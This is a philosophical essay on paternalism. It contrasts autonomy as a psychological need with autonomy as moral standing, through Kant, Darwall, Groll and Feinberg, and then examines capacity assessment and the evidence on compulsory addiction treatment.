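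Riley is right that Mill knew how badly people choose, and his reading does make the principle absolute. But it depends almost entirely on the infinite value, and it is hard to see why anyone who did not already accept the principle would believe in that value. It would also make the psychological research irrelevant. If the smoker's right to choose has infinite weight, it doesn't matter whether she is happier for having chosen, or whether she dies at 60. On Turner's reading both would matter, and Mill would have to give up the absolute ban if doctors could reliably tell when a patient was about to make a disastrous mistake.

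## Autonomy as a need and autonomy as a moral standing

Riley protects the smoker's right to choose by giving it infinite weight within a theory of happiness. Followers of Kant also think the choice is hers, but they do not treat her right to make it as a kind of happiness. They often call this right "autonomy", the same word psychologists use for a need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomy is a central value both for Kantians and in Mill's liberalism. Because philosophers and psychologists share the word, it is easy to conclude that a doctor has respected a patient's autonomy just because the patient feels autonomous.

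Autonomy as a need is a condition a person is in. It comes in degrees, and psychologists can measure it, at least roughly. The smoker might score 5 out of 7 in March and 3 in April, after a bad month at work. People can also trade autonomy against other needs. Someone who moves in with her sister's family may feel less free but also less lonely, and be better off overall.

Autonomy as a moral standing is authority over one's own decisions that other people must respect. The smoker has as much of it in April as in March, because her feelings do not affect whether the decision is hers. She can hand a decision to someone else, and her authority does not cover other people's decisions, such as how her doctor spends his evenings. This authority also differs from actual control. If a doctor hides the tablets from her, she loses some control but keeps her authority over the decision, which is why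 he wrongs her.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch draws a similar distinction between "nonalienation", living in line with one's own commitments, and "sovereignty", being the one who decides. If an unconscious patient arrives at a hospital and the staff choose the treatment that fits her values, they protect her nonalienation, but she has not exercised her sovereignty. In later work, Enoch adds that autonomy itself makes a life better, and that a life is more autonomous the more control the person has over it. Control can therefore be part of a person's good, and in that role it comes in degrees, as a need does. Autonomy as a moral standing is a reason for others not to take that control from her, even if they would give her something better in return.

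### What Kant's formula forbids

Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating people merely as means, and the word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time. The smoker uses her doctor to get a prescription, and he uses her to earn a living. Neither does anything wrong, provided each can decide whether to take part.

The borrower who makes a false promise clearly breaks the rule, because he uses the lender for his own benefit. A doctor who deceives the smoker for her benefit does not exploit her in that way. But the formula also requires him to treat her as an end, as someone whose own purposes count, and he has replaced her purposes with his. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that one can benefit another person only according to that person's idea of happiness, with exceptions for young children and the insane. The doctor may tell the smoker that she would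 be happier without cigarettes, and help her quit if she agrees, but he may not force the benefit on her.

Kant might still have criticized the smoker. The formula covers her own humanity too, and he condemned people who dull their minds with drink. He did not conclude that anyone may force them to stop, because he thought people could rightly enforce only duties owed to others.

Kant himself used "autonomy" in yet another sense, to mean the will's capacity to give itself a law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, such a will operates independently of appetite and happiness. In SDT, by contrast, doing something because one enjoys it is a model case of autonomy. Wood, a philosopher sympathetic to Kant, says people are usually drawn to Kantian ethics by its respect for the human capacity to direct one's own life according to rational principles. The moral standing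 comes from that respect for a capacity, so a person can have it even while acting on appetite.

### Whose decision it is

Darwall distinguishes autonomy as benefit from autonomy as claim. A middle-aged daughter whose parents urge her to eat broccoli could answer them in two ways. She could say that their pestering makes her miserable and that she would do better choosing her own food. That gives anyone who can improve her life a reason to leave her alone, but the reason disappears if the pestering turns out to do her good. Or she could demand that they stop because what she eats is her business, as someone whose foot is being stood on could demand that the other person move. Her parents are then answerable to her, and may owe her an apology if they carry on.

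A claim also counts against trade-offs that a benefit would allow. Suppose a doctor could deceive one patient so shockingly that two colleagues would each decide not to deceive a patient of their own. If all that matters is how much autonomy patients have, he should do it, because one deception is better than two. But if each patient has a claim, he has a reason not to deceive his own patient, and she can object that he had no right to sacrifice her decision for the sake of other patients. In Darwall's version, one interference prevents one other, so someone who only counted interferences would have no reason to prefer either course. This does not make the claim absolute, and Darwall says that it holds within certain limits.

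In 2000, Seana Shiffrin gave an influential account of paternalism as putting one's own judgment or agency in place of someone else's. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, quotes her definition. On it, A behaves paternalistically towards B if A's behaviour:

- aims to affect B, or matters that are legitimately B's to control
- substitutes A's judgment or agency for B's
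- is directed at B's own interests, or at other matters legitimately within B's control
- rests on A's view that her own judgment or agency in the matter is, or probably is, better than B's.

On Shiffrin's account, A can act paternalistically without trying to help B. In one of Shiffrin's examples, an audience member at a conference is asking an important question badly, and a colleague cuts in and asks it properly because she wants to hear the answer. Fox thinks it is odd to call this paternalism, and would keep the word for people who act out of care for the person they override. That seems closer to ordinary usage, but Shiffrin is right that caring about someone does not settle whether one may take over her decision. Fox agrees that paternalists fail to recognize the other person as someone entitled to run her own life. But he denies that this insult is unique to paternalism, and thinks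 that genuine concern makes the paternalist less blameworthy.

Groll gives the most exact description of what the standing requires. In his example, Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands this but refuses the operation because he thinks it is not worth the risk. Suppose his doctor weighs everything that bears on his good, including how much he wants to avoid surgery, and concludes that he is better off without it. She tells him that she has decided against the operation because he does not want it. Bob is upset and replies, "It was not your decision to make!"

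In Groll's terms, she has treated Bob's will as substantially decisive, meaning that it was the deciding factor in her judgment of what was good for him. She should have treated it as structurally decisive, meaning that it settled what to do regardless of what she thought was good for him. Her approach would have suited another patient, Carl, who needs the same tube but is too confused to weigh the risks. Carl cannot make an authoritative refusal, but forcing surgery on a terrified man might do him more harm than good, so whoever decides for him still has to consider what he wants.

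A doctor who leaves decisions with his patients only because studies suggest they do better that way resembles Bob's doctor. His patients get the same choices a Kantian doctor would give them, and most would never notice a difference. According to the third premise of the convergence argument, leaving a decision with a person counts as respecting her, but on Groll's account the adviser's reason for leaving it with her also matters.

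This may seem too demanding, since Bob did avoid the operation. Van Oosterum calls the general approach the exclusionary strategy, because the person's will excludes certain considerations, and distinguishes two versions of it. If a refusal means the doctor must not be motivated by her view of Bob's good, she did something wrong even though she did not operate. If it means only that his good cannot justify operating, it is less clear what she did wrong, because there was no operation to justify.

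### Thriving after a secret intervention

In another of Groll's cases, Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest, who would be very upset if he knew. Suppose also that Ernest has told his friends to leave his debts to him, and that he never finds out. He sees the balance fall and credits his new budget. He feels capable and in charge, and he is better company now that he has stopped worrying. All his needs are better satisfied than before, but Sabina has still overruled him on something that was his to decide.

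It is not obvious which right she has violated. Fox describes a similar case in which Angus is trying to quit smoking, and his brother Malcolm buys up all the cartons of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops first thing every morning. Fox thinks Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights or liberties but is clearly paternalistic, because he treats his brother like a child and bypasses his judgment.

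Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, considers Fatima, who loves loud concerts and whose doctors have warned that she may lose her hearing within a year. If someone hides her car keys to keep her at home, she can complain that the keys are hers. Angus has no such complaint, because Malcolm paid for the cigarettes. If both acts are wrong for the same reason, there must be a right over the decision itself. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, says that Groll defends the view that overriding competent adults for their own good always violates such a right.

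Groll was less sure in his earlier article. He imagined two company owners who ban trans fats from the staff canteen for the sake of their employees' health. Eleanor bans them although every employee objects, while Zella bans them because her employees asked her to and convinced her that it would be good for them. Neither owner thinks she needs permission, so neither treats the employees' will as structurally decisive, but Groll finds only Eleanor's ban objectionable. He suggests that Eleanor is at fault because she acts on the belief that her employees are likely to judge badly. But he admits that he has not explained why acting on such a belief is wrong when it is true. A paternalist who knows that someone is about to make a bad mistake needs that explanation.

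### Choosing to stay under pressure

The standing can also be intact while the need goes unmet. Suppose a dancer works for a director who shames her in front of the company, threatens to give her roles away and never explains himself. A kinder director offers her a place at the same pay, but after visiting his company she turns him down because she thinks its work is less good. She dreads most mornings and would score low on felt autonomy, and SDT researchers would expect her to be happier in the other job. A friend who secretly got her dismissed so that she would take that job might satisfy her needs better, but would violate her standing.

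SDT researchers could reply that she is autonomous after all, because she endorses staying. That may be true of her decision, but it does not make her days at work feel any freer. She also might not fully endorse the decision. If she stays mainly because leaving would make her feel like a traitor, her motivation is controlled. Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, argues that forcibly suppressing competent people's acts offends their dignity, even when those acts are nonautonomous and self-harming. If that is right, the dancer keeps her moral standing even when she acts from guilt. Her friend can ask her whether guilt is a good reason to stay, but should not engineer her decision.

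None of this is a defence of the director. He may be failing to respect her by humiliating her, whether or not she puts up with it.

### Can there be a wrong without a harm?

Welfarists, who think that only wellbeing ultimately matters, can explain much of this without appealing to a separate moral standing. Overruling people usually upsets them, damages trust and leaves them with choices that suit them badly, so a society benefits from teaching its members to stay out of each other's decisions and to feel indignant when someone interferes. On this view, people feel the same indignation about Ernest's case, even though the story leaves out the harms that usually justify it.

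Arneson goes further in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Feinberg, a leading defender of personal sovereignty, objected that paternalists put a person's good above her right. Arneson doubts that this ranking is wrong. If the ranking is acceptable, he thinks philosophers should return to Mill's broadly utilitarian liberalism and reconsider Mill's arguments for an absolute ban on paternalism, which Arneson finds inadequate. He expects them to conclude that hard paternalism can be acceptable and is sometimes even required.

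Kantians answer by pointing to wrongs that nobody discovers. In a stock example from legal philosophy, a man lets himself into a stranger's house while the owner is at work, naps in the owner's bed and leaves no trace. The owner is no worse off, but most people would say that the man wronged him. Ernest, too, would be angry if he found out about the payments, and his anger would be about what Sabina had already done before he knew. Thomas Nagel argued similarly in 1970 that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, not the other way round.

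Nagel used his point to argue that some things harm people who never learn of them, so it does not settle the matter. A welfarist can agree, and count Ernest's loss of control as a harm he does not feel. But then a large enough benefit would make up for that harm, and Sabina would have nothing to answer for once his debts were gone. Many people would think she still owed him an explanation, and perhaps an apology. Darwall's idea of a claim explains this better, unless the welfarist is right that the remaining unease is only a useful habit.

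Kantians seem to have the stronger argument that harmless wrongs exist, but the example of the nap does not show that such wrongs are serious. Someone who broke into the house to put out a fire would have an excellent excuse, and a doctor who deceives the smoker may be preventing her death from lung cancer. To show that the doctor must not deceive her, Kantians have to explain why the wrong is so serious, and examples chosen for being harmless cannot do that.

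### Philosophers who build on the psychology

Arvanitis and Kalliris start from SDT and object to paternalism because of its effects on people. They argue that it undermines "self-authorship" (living by one's own principles, values and choices) and can thwart the three needs. They also think that rights against interference are only part of what matters, since a homeless beggar may have all of them and still have almost no room to shape her life. This is a good reason not to treat moral standing as all that matters, because a doctor could fully respect the smoker's authority and still give her no help.

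Their account handles Ernest's case less well. They object to manipulating people or exploiting their biases, even when people remain free to choose, but Sabina does neither. Their basic test is whether the person assents to the influence, and they allow some mild interventions that the person is very likely to endorse. Sabina's payments fail that test if Ernest would be furious. If she could predict that he would eventually approve and thank her, the payments might pass, even though he had told her to stay out of it. On Darwall's view, she would still need his permission.

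They come closer to recognizing a moral standing when they discuss religious communities such as the Amish. Once children have had an education that supports their needs, the life they choose is "no business of the state", even if it contains very little freedom. But their reason is that people can endorse such a life as their own, so they would need another reason to leave the dancer alone if she stayed out of guilt. Kalliris (2017), in *Self-Authorship, Well-being and Paternalism*, requires paternalists to justify restricting a person's autonomy, which is weaker than giving the person the final say.

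In a 2013 chapter, the philosopher Randall Curren, Ryan and Deci relate SDT to Aristotle's idea of flourishing. The comparison suits the theory, because Aristotle also asks what makes a human life go well. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Autonomy in Self-Determination Theory*, Arvanitis and Kalliris (2023) propose that the theory can also help explain moral autonomy. Darwall uses that term for choosing according to one's own moral convictions, which he distinguishes from the claim to decide for oneself. SDT might fully explain how the smoker comes to live by her convictions without showing what her doctor owes her when she refuses his advice.

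## What happens to the case against paternalism if the evidence changes

Anyone who opposes paternalism only because it harms people has to stop opposing it wherever it helps them. This contingency objection applies to every defence of liberty that rests on wellbeing alone, as Mill's is meant to.

1. Paternalism is wrong only because it leaves people worse off.
2. In some cases, paternalism leaves the person better off.

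Conclusion: in those cases, paternalism is not wrong.

Fitzjames Stephen was happy to accept this. The Spectator's 1873 review, *Mr. Stephen on Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, quotes him as saying that asking whether liberty is good or bad is as irrational as asking whether fire is, because both depend on time, place and circumstance. Sidgwick, in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, disliked much of the book but agreed with Stephen on this point. He was a utilitarian himself, and he thought Mill had forgotten the limits of the utilitarian method by looking for absolute practical maxims.

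The essay *John Stuart Mill* describes critics' complaint that a utilitarian case for liberty is "permanently defeasible and reversible", and suggests in response that perhaps no social philosophy can avoid assumptions about what people are like. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks moral principles should not depend on facts at all. But it still matters which facts the case for liberty depends on, and how likely they are to turn out differently.

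### Three ways the evidence could fail

New research could plausibly overturn the general finding that supporting people's autonomy makes them better off, because the evidence for a lasting benefit is thin. But a finding of no benefit would not make paternalism harmless. Advisers who took over people's decisions would still make mistakes, as Mill argued, and those people would have to live with the consequences. Justifying paternalism as a general policy would require evidence that people usually do better when someone else decides for them, and the trials do not suggest that.

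The finding could also hold on average but fail for some people. Sheeran and colleagues put the average effect of supportive programmes on health behaviour at d = 0.23, or about 0.15 after correcting for bias. Suppose scores with and without a programme are normally distributed and equally spread out. Then a randomly chosen person who received the programme does better than a randomly chosen person who did not about 56% of the time if d is 0.23, and about 54% of the time if d is 0.15. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. (To get these figures, divide d by √2 and look up the share of a normal distribution that lies below the result.)

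The 56% comes from comparing two different people, so it is not the share of people who benefit. To know whether someone benefits, we would have to compare how she does with the programme and how she would have done without it. The two invented cases below have the same average effect in standard deviations but very different shares of people who benefit.

| | Everyone gains a little | Most gain and some lose |
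|---|---|---|
| Effect on each person | +0.23 for everyone | +0.5 for 70%, −0.4 for 30% |
| Average effect | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Chance that a random person with the programme does better than one without | 56% | 56% |
| Share who benefit | 100% | 70% |

We cannot tell from the average effect which case is closer to the truth. Sheeran and colleagues also found that the size of the effect generally did not vary with the sample, programme or study method. If some people do worse with support, advisers will find little in these trials to help identify them.

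Supporting someone's autonomy could also be best for her in general but worse for her in a single decision. Suppose a woman who runs her life well finds a lump in her breast and refuses a biopsy. She understands the risk, but she hates hospitals and would rather not know. Her doctor is nearly certain that the biopsy would lead to life-saving treatment, and he could get her to have the biopsy by telling her that her insurer requires it.

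The wellbeing argument against paternalism could fail for a particular person or decision even if the evidence did not change. Trials average over many people and decisions, so even perfect trials of autonomy support could not rule this out. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, makes a similar criticism of Mill. He thinks Mill showed that people always lose something when others forcibly replace their judgment, but could not show that this loss always outweighs the harm prevented.

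### An adviser who can predict the exceptions

Suppose the right-hand column of the table described wellbeing instead of health behaviour, and that the alternative to support was to overrule the person. Counting a tenth of a standard deviation as one point, 70 people in 100 would be 5 points better off if the adviser left the decision with them, and the other 30 would be 4 points worse off. These figures leave out any harm that people suffer simply from being overruled. If *q* is the chance that a particular person is one of the 30, overruling her changes her wellbeing on average by

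4 × *q* − 5 × (1 − *q*)

| Chance that she is an exception | Average change from overruling her |
|---|---|
| 30% (he knows only the averages) | −2.3 |
| 60% | +0.4 |
| 90% | +3.1 |
| 100% | +4.0 |

An adviser who knows only that supporting autonomy improves wellbeing on average should leave everyone's decisions alone. But suppose he has a test, and nine in ten of the people it picks out would be better off if he overruled them. If he cares only about wellbeing, he should overrule everyone the test picks out. His choice changes because he knows more about the person, even though the average effect of support is the same.

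### Should he follow a rule anyway?

One reply is that advisers should follow a rule against overruling people, because they will often misjudge the exceptions. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives four reasons why people who care about consequences should usually follow rules instead of calculating case by case:

- They often do not know what their options are or what would follow from them.
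- Finding out can cost more than it is worth. Hooker imagines spending months choosing between two cheap bicycles, while losing 45 minutes each working day by walking.
- Their own interests distort their calculations.
- Nobody could rely on people who would lie or break a promise whenever their calculations favoured it.

Better predictions reduce an adviser's ignorance, and if they are easy to obtain, they also reduce the burden of finding out. Stephen wanted the law to stay out of family life and friendship. Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993) explains that he compared such interference to using a pair of tongs to remove an eyelash from someone's eye. That is a good reason to avoid clumsy interference, but it would not rule out a more precise kind.

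Bias is harder to fix. A doctor whose clinic earns money from biopsies may overestimate how much his patients need them, and a more accurate test will not help much if he decides how to use the results.

The need for trust may still be a reason against lying even if the doctor is right every time he lies. His patients cannot easily check his record, and if they know that he lies when he thinks it best, they have reason to doubt everything he tells them. If the loss of trust from each lie did 1 point of harm, that would rule out lying when he is 60% sure, but not when he is 90% sure. The need for trust is also an odd reason to give the woman with the lump, because it implies that lying to her would be fine if it did not make other patients less trusting.

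Better predictions also make a better rule possible. Doctors could promise never to overrule a patient unless a proven test supported doing so and a second doctor agreed. With enough exceptions of this kind, the rule would allow whatever a case-by-case calculation allows. Law (1999) examines the traditional objection that rule-consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules with the best consequences, either collapses into case-by-case calculation in this way or is incoherent. Law rejects the reply that following rules has better results, because that reply confuses a good way of making decisions with what makes an act right.

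According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bentham thought people may sometimes promote utility best by not aiming at it directly, but he still judged conduct by its utility. A rule never to lie may therefore be good advice for doctors. But if the lie did save the woman's life, the rule shows at most that her doctor took an unwise risk, not that he wronged her.

### Counting the harm of being overruled

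Another reply is that the calculation leaves out what people lose by being overruled. The Spectator's reviewer argued that a chosen good is worth so much more than a forced one that others should tolerate "a considerable margin of evil chosen" before interfering.

The size of that margin depends on how well the adviser can predict who is an exception. When he is 60% sure that the person is one, he should not overrule her if being overruled would itself cause a loss of more than 0.4 points. This threshold rises to 3.1 points when he is 90% sure and to 4 when he is certain, because better predictions increase the expected benefit of overruling her while the harm of being overruled stays the same.

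The biopsy might give the woman another thirty years of life, which far outweighs the small lasting effect the research suggests. Insisting that she suffers an enormous loss she does not feel comes very close to saying that the decision was hers, whatever its effect on her wellbeing.

### Respect as a separate objection

The critic could say that and reject the first premise of the contingency objection. The critic would then be relying on the respect complaint as well as the harm complaint, both of which Sunstein traces to Mill in *Behavioral economics and paternalism*. If the two complaints are independent, new evidence could defeat the harm complaint without defeating the respect complaint.

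If welfarists are right that indignation at being overruled is only a useful habit, evidence that overruling people helps them would weaken both the complaint that paternalism harms people and the complaint that it disrespects them. But Feinberg defends the second complaint without appealing to harm. He argues that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", so that person should decide what to do with it, for better or worse.

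Feinberg supports this by asking readers to imagine that someone has overruled them. If they had made a factual mistake, they would be glad to have it corrected. But if they disagreed with that person about what matters in life or which risks are worth taking, they would not want someone else's values to replace their own. He concludes that people must have a "right to err". This fits the woman with the lump well, because her doctor has no fact to correct.

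How much the right protects her depends on whether anything can outweigh it. Feinberg compares a person's authority over her life to a country's sovereignty. Even a single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, though less seriously than fighter jets over its capital would. On this model, no benefit to the woman could justify overruling her, so her doctor's predictions make no difference.

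Feinberg also describes, but rejects, a compromise that gives autonomy and wellbeing independent weight and balances them against each other. Predictions matter again on this view. If the right to decide counted for 3.5 points in the earlier calculation, it would protect a person from an adviser who was 90% sure but not from one who was certain. So even with respect added as a separate objection, better predictions can weaken the case against paternalism unless the right to decide is absolute.

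In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson calls such absolutism "fanaticism". He points out that a seat-belt law takes away very little of a person's control over her life, while a religious government that dictates almost every important choice takes away nearly all of it. He thinks it right to interfere when someone stands to gain a great deal and would lose hardly any control.

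Feinberg answers that a liberal who wants to allow seat belt laws should limit personal sovereignty to the most important decisions in life and make it absolute there, rather than treat such laws as minor violations that a benefit can outweigh. That doesn't help the woman's doctor, because whether to seek treatment for a possible cancer is surely one of the most important decisions.

### Accepting the result

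Some philosophers accept that paternalism is permissible when it works. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism, proposes a cost-benefit test under which paternalism is fine, and may even be mandatory, if its benefits outweigh its costs. Better predictions strengthen this position.

Arneson argues for a similar conclusion with one of Feinberg's examples, a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg looks for reasons for the law that are not paternalistic, such as that some hikers do not think about the danger, that the public may have to pay for injured hikers' hospital care, and that hunters suffer when they shoot someone by accident. Arneson then imagines that every hiker knows the risk and carries insurance, and that the hunters feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is sensible,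 because it protects the hikers.

He also objects that banning paternalism is unfair. People who choose well have little to gain from paternalism, while people who choose badly might gain a lot and tend to have worse lives to begin with. A ban would therefore mostly benefit people who are already better off. This is a strong argument for some general laws, such as the one about red clothing, which treat everyone alike. It is a weaker reason for an adviser to single someone out as a bad chooser and overrule her, because that insults her in a way a general law does not.

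Accepting the result also means that the woman has no complaint against a doctor whose lie saved her life, unless respect matters in itself. Arneson's argument is compatible with that, because he attacks the claim that nothing can outweigh a right to decide for oneself, and one can reject that claim and still accept the right.

### What if freedom made people miserable?

A view based only on respect faces the opposite worry. Suppose researchers found that people who make their own decisions are almost always miserable, and that they cheer up when someone else takes over. Overruling them without consent would still be wrong on this view. Feinberg would accept this, because he thinks autonomy is more important than wellbeing.

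This is less harsh than it sounds. Feinberg says that some people have got along well with very little freedom, and that anyone may trade freedom for other goods, including contentment, if her choice is voluntary and informed. Most people in the miserable world could therefore ask someone else to decide for them, as some patients already do. Only those who insisted on deciding for themselves would have to stay miserable.

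Advisers can also use evidence while respecting people's autonomy. As Arneson explains, Feinberg protects only choices that are voluntary enough, and he demands more voluntariness when the likely harm is serious or permanent. Research can help show whether people understand a risk or have made an error in reasoning. If it showed that most people hate making decisions, advisers would have good reason to offer to decide for them, but would still need to ask first.

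An absolute right would protect the choice of people who refuse the offer, however much they suffered. That is hard to accept if a single small interference could spare them decades of misery. A strong but not absolute right is more plausible, because it would protect them from interference for moderate benefits but not for enormous ones. Someone would then have to judge how large the benefit must be and whether a particular interference would produce it, and the second judgment depends on evidence about wellbeing.

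## Crisis, addiction and impaired capacity

Feinberg's right to decide covers only choices that are voluntary enough, so somebody has to judge whether a choice meets that standard. In medicine, doctors and sometimes judges do this by assessing decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. In most countries, an adult who has capacity may refuse treatment for a physical illness even if she will die without it. If she lacks capacity, someone else decides for her.

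### How doctors assess capacity

Most assessments look for four abilities. A doctor assessing the woman who refuses a biopsy would check them roughly like this:

- Understanding: she can explain in her own words what a biopsy is and what the lump might be.
- Appreciation: she accepts that the facts apply to her. If she agrees that lumps like hers can be cancer but insists that hers cannot, because she has always been lucky, she understands the risk without appreciating it.
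- Reasoning: she can compare having the biopsy with not having it, and say what each would probably mean for her life.
- Choice: she can state a decision and keep to it long enough for others to act on it.

Appreciation is probably the hardest to test. According to *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a 2025 review of the instruments, some test whether patients acknowledge their illness and others test whether they can foresee the consequences of a decision. A few also cover distrust of medical staff, though a patient whom doctors have treated badly may have good reason for it. *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity* notes that some accounts of reasoning require true beliefs as premises. That seems too strict, because a doctor who thinks a patient's religion is false could then discount any refusal based on it.

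A person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. In an English case from 1994, a man with schizophrenia who believed he was a famous doctor refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. The surgeon gave him a 15% chance of surviving without the operation, and the judge found that he understood this risk, believed it and had weighed it. The hospital therefore could not operate without his consent, and he survived and kept the foot.

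Capacity also changes over time. *Admission to intensive care*, a 2026 article about very old patients, recommends relieving pain, improving sleep and dealing with poor hearing or eyesight before assessing them, and repeating the assessment. But staff interviewed for *Assessing Older Adults’ Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* said that some colleagues treat capacity as all or nothing, and worried that one assessment might carry over to all of a patient's later decisions.

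*Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* adds that assessors may set a higher standard when a decision is riskier. The woman with the lump might therefore pass if she accepted the biopsy and fail if she refused it, even though she has to understand the same facts either way. Wrongly finding that she has capacity does more harm when refusing could kill her, which is a good reason to check more carefully. But a doctor who wants her to have the biopsy could keep raising the standard until she fails.

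*Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* reports that Swedish psychiatrists, when describing capacity, mentioned whether the patient makes a medically sound decision, and that some took a need for compulsory treatment as a sign of incapacity. If capacity required sound decisions, no capable patient could ever make a ruinous one, and the conflict between protecting patients' welfare and respecting their choices would disappear by definition.

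### When welfare and respect really conflict

Suppose a man who injects heroin comes to hospital with an infected heart valve. He needs several weeks of antibiotics and will probably die without them. On the second night he pulls out his drip and says he is leaving.

A patient who is delirious with fever and thinks the nurses are burglars lacks capacity. Keeping him in hospital serves his welfare and does not override any decision he is able to make. The staff still owe him respect and should follow what they know of his wishes.

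If a patient is in withdrawal, sweating and unable to follow a conversation for long, his capacity to decide is doubtful. The doctor can often resolve the doubt by treating the withdrawal and asking him again in a few hours. Holding him until then is soft paternalism, like stopping the man in Mill's example from crossing a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe.

But suppose his withdrawal is under control. He explains the infection accurately, says he expects to die of it, and wants to leave because he cannot bear hospitals. He has capacity and is making a disastrous choice. Protecting his welfare and respecting his choice fully conflict only in a case like this, and better communication may not remove the conflict.

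Addiction makes it hard to tell these situations apart. A person may pass all four tests while craving determines what he does, and some of the Swedish psychiatrists therefore counted impulse control as part of capacity. But many people who use drugs make competent decisions about their health, so a diagnosis of addiction is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity.

### Outside pressure and wanting to change

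The eight-week alcohol study mentioned earlier, in which patients with more autonomous motivation stayed longer, also measured outside pressure. Ryan, Plant and O'Malley (1995), in *Initial motivations for alcohol treatment*, developed a questionnaire about reasons for seeking treatment with 109 outpatients at an American clinic, then gave a revised version to 98 others and followed them. Patients with strong internalized motivation who also reported strong external pressure attended best and stayed longest. Those with little internalized motivation did worst, however much pressure they reported. Patrick and Williams later described these patients as mandated, but the original abstract describes the 98 as seeking treatment, so the results may not apply to court-ordered patients.

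Pressure looked worse in a study of treatment with methadone, a medicine that replaces heroin and similar drugs. Zeldman, Ryan and Fiscella (2004), in *Motivation, autonomy support, and entity beliefs*, followed 74 patients for six months. Patients who had more internal motivation, or who felt that staff supported their autonomy, had fewer positive urine tests, attended more reliably and more often earned the right to take doses home. Patients with more external motivation attended less reliably and had more positive tests, and those with high external and low internal motivation did particularly badly.

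Pressure was therefore associated with better results among alcohol patients who also wanted to change, but showed no sign of helping the methadone patients. It did not make up for not wanting to change in either study. Both studies were small, and neither assigned pressure at random. The methadone patients under the most pressure may have been those already in the most trouble with the law or their families.

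A larger Canadian study partly supports the alcohol result. *Application of Self-Determination Theory to Substance Use and Its Treatment* (Herchenroeder, Kracke-Bock and colleagues, 2024), a review of 38 studies, describes how Wild and others followed 325 people entering residential treatment. Among those legally required to attend, people with little motivation of either kind dropped out faster than highly motivated people, and those with more controlled motivation were more mentally involved in treatment six weeks later. This fits poorly with SDT, which predicts that controlled motivation is a poor basis for change. A court order may at least get someone into treatment, where they may find their own reasons to change.

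### Compulsory treatment for addiction

Courts and doctors can force people into treatment as well as pressure them. Collins (2025), in *Narrative Review of the Literature on Involuntary Treatment for Substance Use Disorder*, separates mandated treatment, which a person accepts to avoid a penalty such as prison, from involuntary treatment in a locked facility. Researchers often mix the two, which makes their reviews hard to interpret.

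In 2023, Bahji and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of coerced treatment, with 354,420 participants. Only seven found better results for coerced than for voluntary patients. Most of those seven found better retention in treatment, and only one found less drug use. Collins counted only eight of the 42 studies as involuntary treatment in the strict sense, and none of those eight showed a clear reduction in drug use. Nobody had compared involuntary treatment with no treatment, although many of these patients would otherwise have gone untreated.

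Collins concludes that involuntary treatment does not work well enough for broad use. Bahji and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the evidence can neither support nor refute the treatment. Their conclusion fits the data better, but a state that wants to lock people up for their own good should have to show that it helps them. Collins's advice against broad use therefore still follows.

Higher completion rates are weak evidence of benefit, because people tend to finish a programme if leaving it means prison. *Use and regulation of involuntary substance use treatment for adults*, a synthesis from McMaster University, found that mandated patients were two to ten times as likely as voluntary patients to complete treatment but reduced their drug use no more. The Sax Institute's *Involuntary treatment for AOD*, an Australian review, found some studies in which involuntary patients later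 used less alcohol or drugs and fewer health services, but rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality.

Researchers have rarely studied the wellbeing of these patients. In *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders*, Campbell, Cowie and colleagues (2026) found 11 studies of court-ordered treatment outside prison, with 4,643 people in total. None of the studies reported quality of life or general functioning. Among 1,533 people, depression was about as common with an order as without one. The pooled comparison of drug tests included ten people.

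Compulsory treatment may still be better than prison. Schalast, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Germany's Compulsory Forensic Addiction Treatment*, compared 274 prisoners with 279 similar offenders whom courts had sent to treatment. Within seven years, 63.4% of the treated group and 80.3% of the prisoners had reoffended. That is a good reason to offer treatment instead of prison, but it mainly concerns the safety of other people, and a paternalistic justification requires a benefit to the patient.

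Involuntary treatment may keep people alive while they are detained. *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* reports on people treated for alcohol problems in New South Wales. Nobody died during 43 person-years of involuntary treatment, but seven people died during the 82 person-years that followed. If the risk of death had been the same in both periods, the chance that all seven deaths would fall after treatment was about 1 in 20. Seven deaths are too few to be sure that detention protects people.

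Collins cites a Swedish study that found people were 2.6 to 3.7 times as likely to die in the first two weeks after leaving compulsory care as later on. People who have stopped taking opioids lose their tolerance, so a dose they used to survive can kill them. *Compulsory care of individuals with severe substance use disorders* (Scarpa, Grahn and Lundgren, 2023) followed 25,125 Swedish adults and found that longer stays in compulsory care were associated with more deaths from alcohol and drugs. The courts probably chose people who were already at higher risk, and statistical matching may not have removed that difference. Swedish compulsory care can last six months without any medical or psychological therapy, so these deaths are partly evidence against detaining people without treating them.

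The man with the infected heart valve is a better candidate for compulsory treatment than most, because a few weeks of antibiotics could cure him. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction's *Involuntary Treatment for Severe Substance Use Disorders* (2025) makes a similar point about infections from injecting, but warns that fear of detention may keep other people away from voluntary care. Detaining him could save his life and still do harm overall if it led other people who inject drugs to avoid treatment for their own infections.

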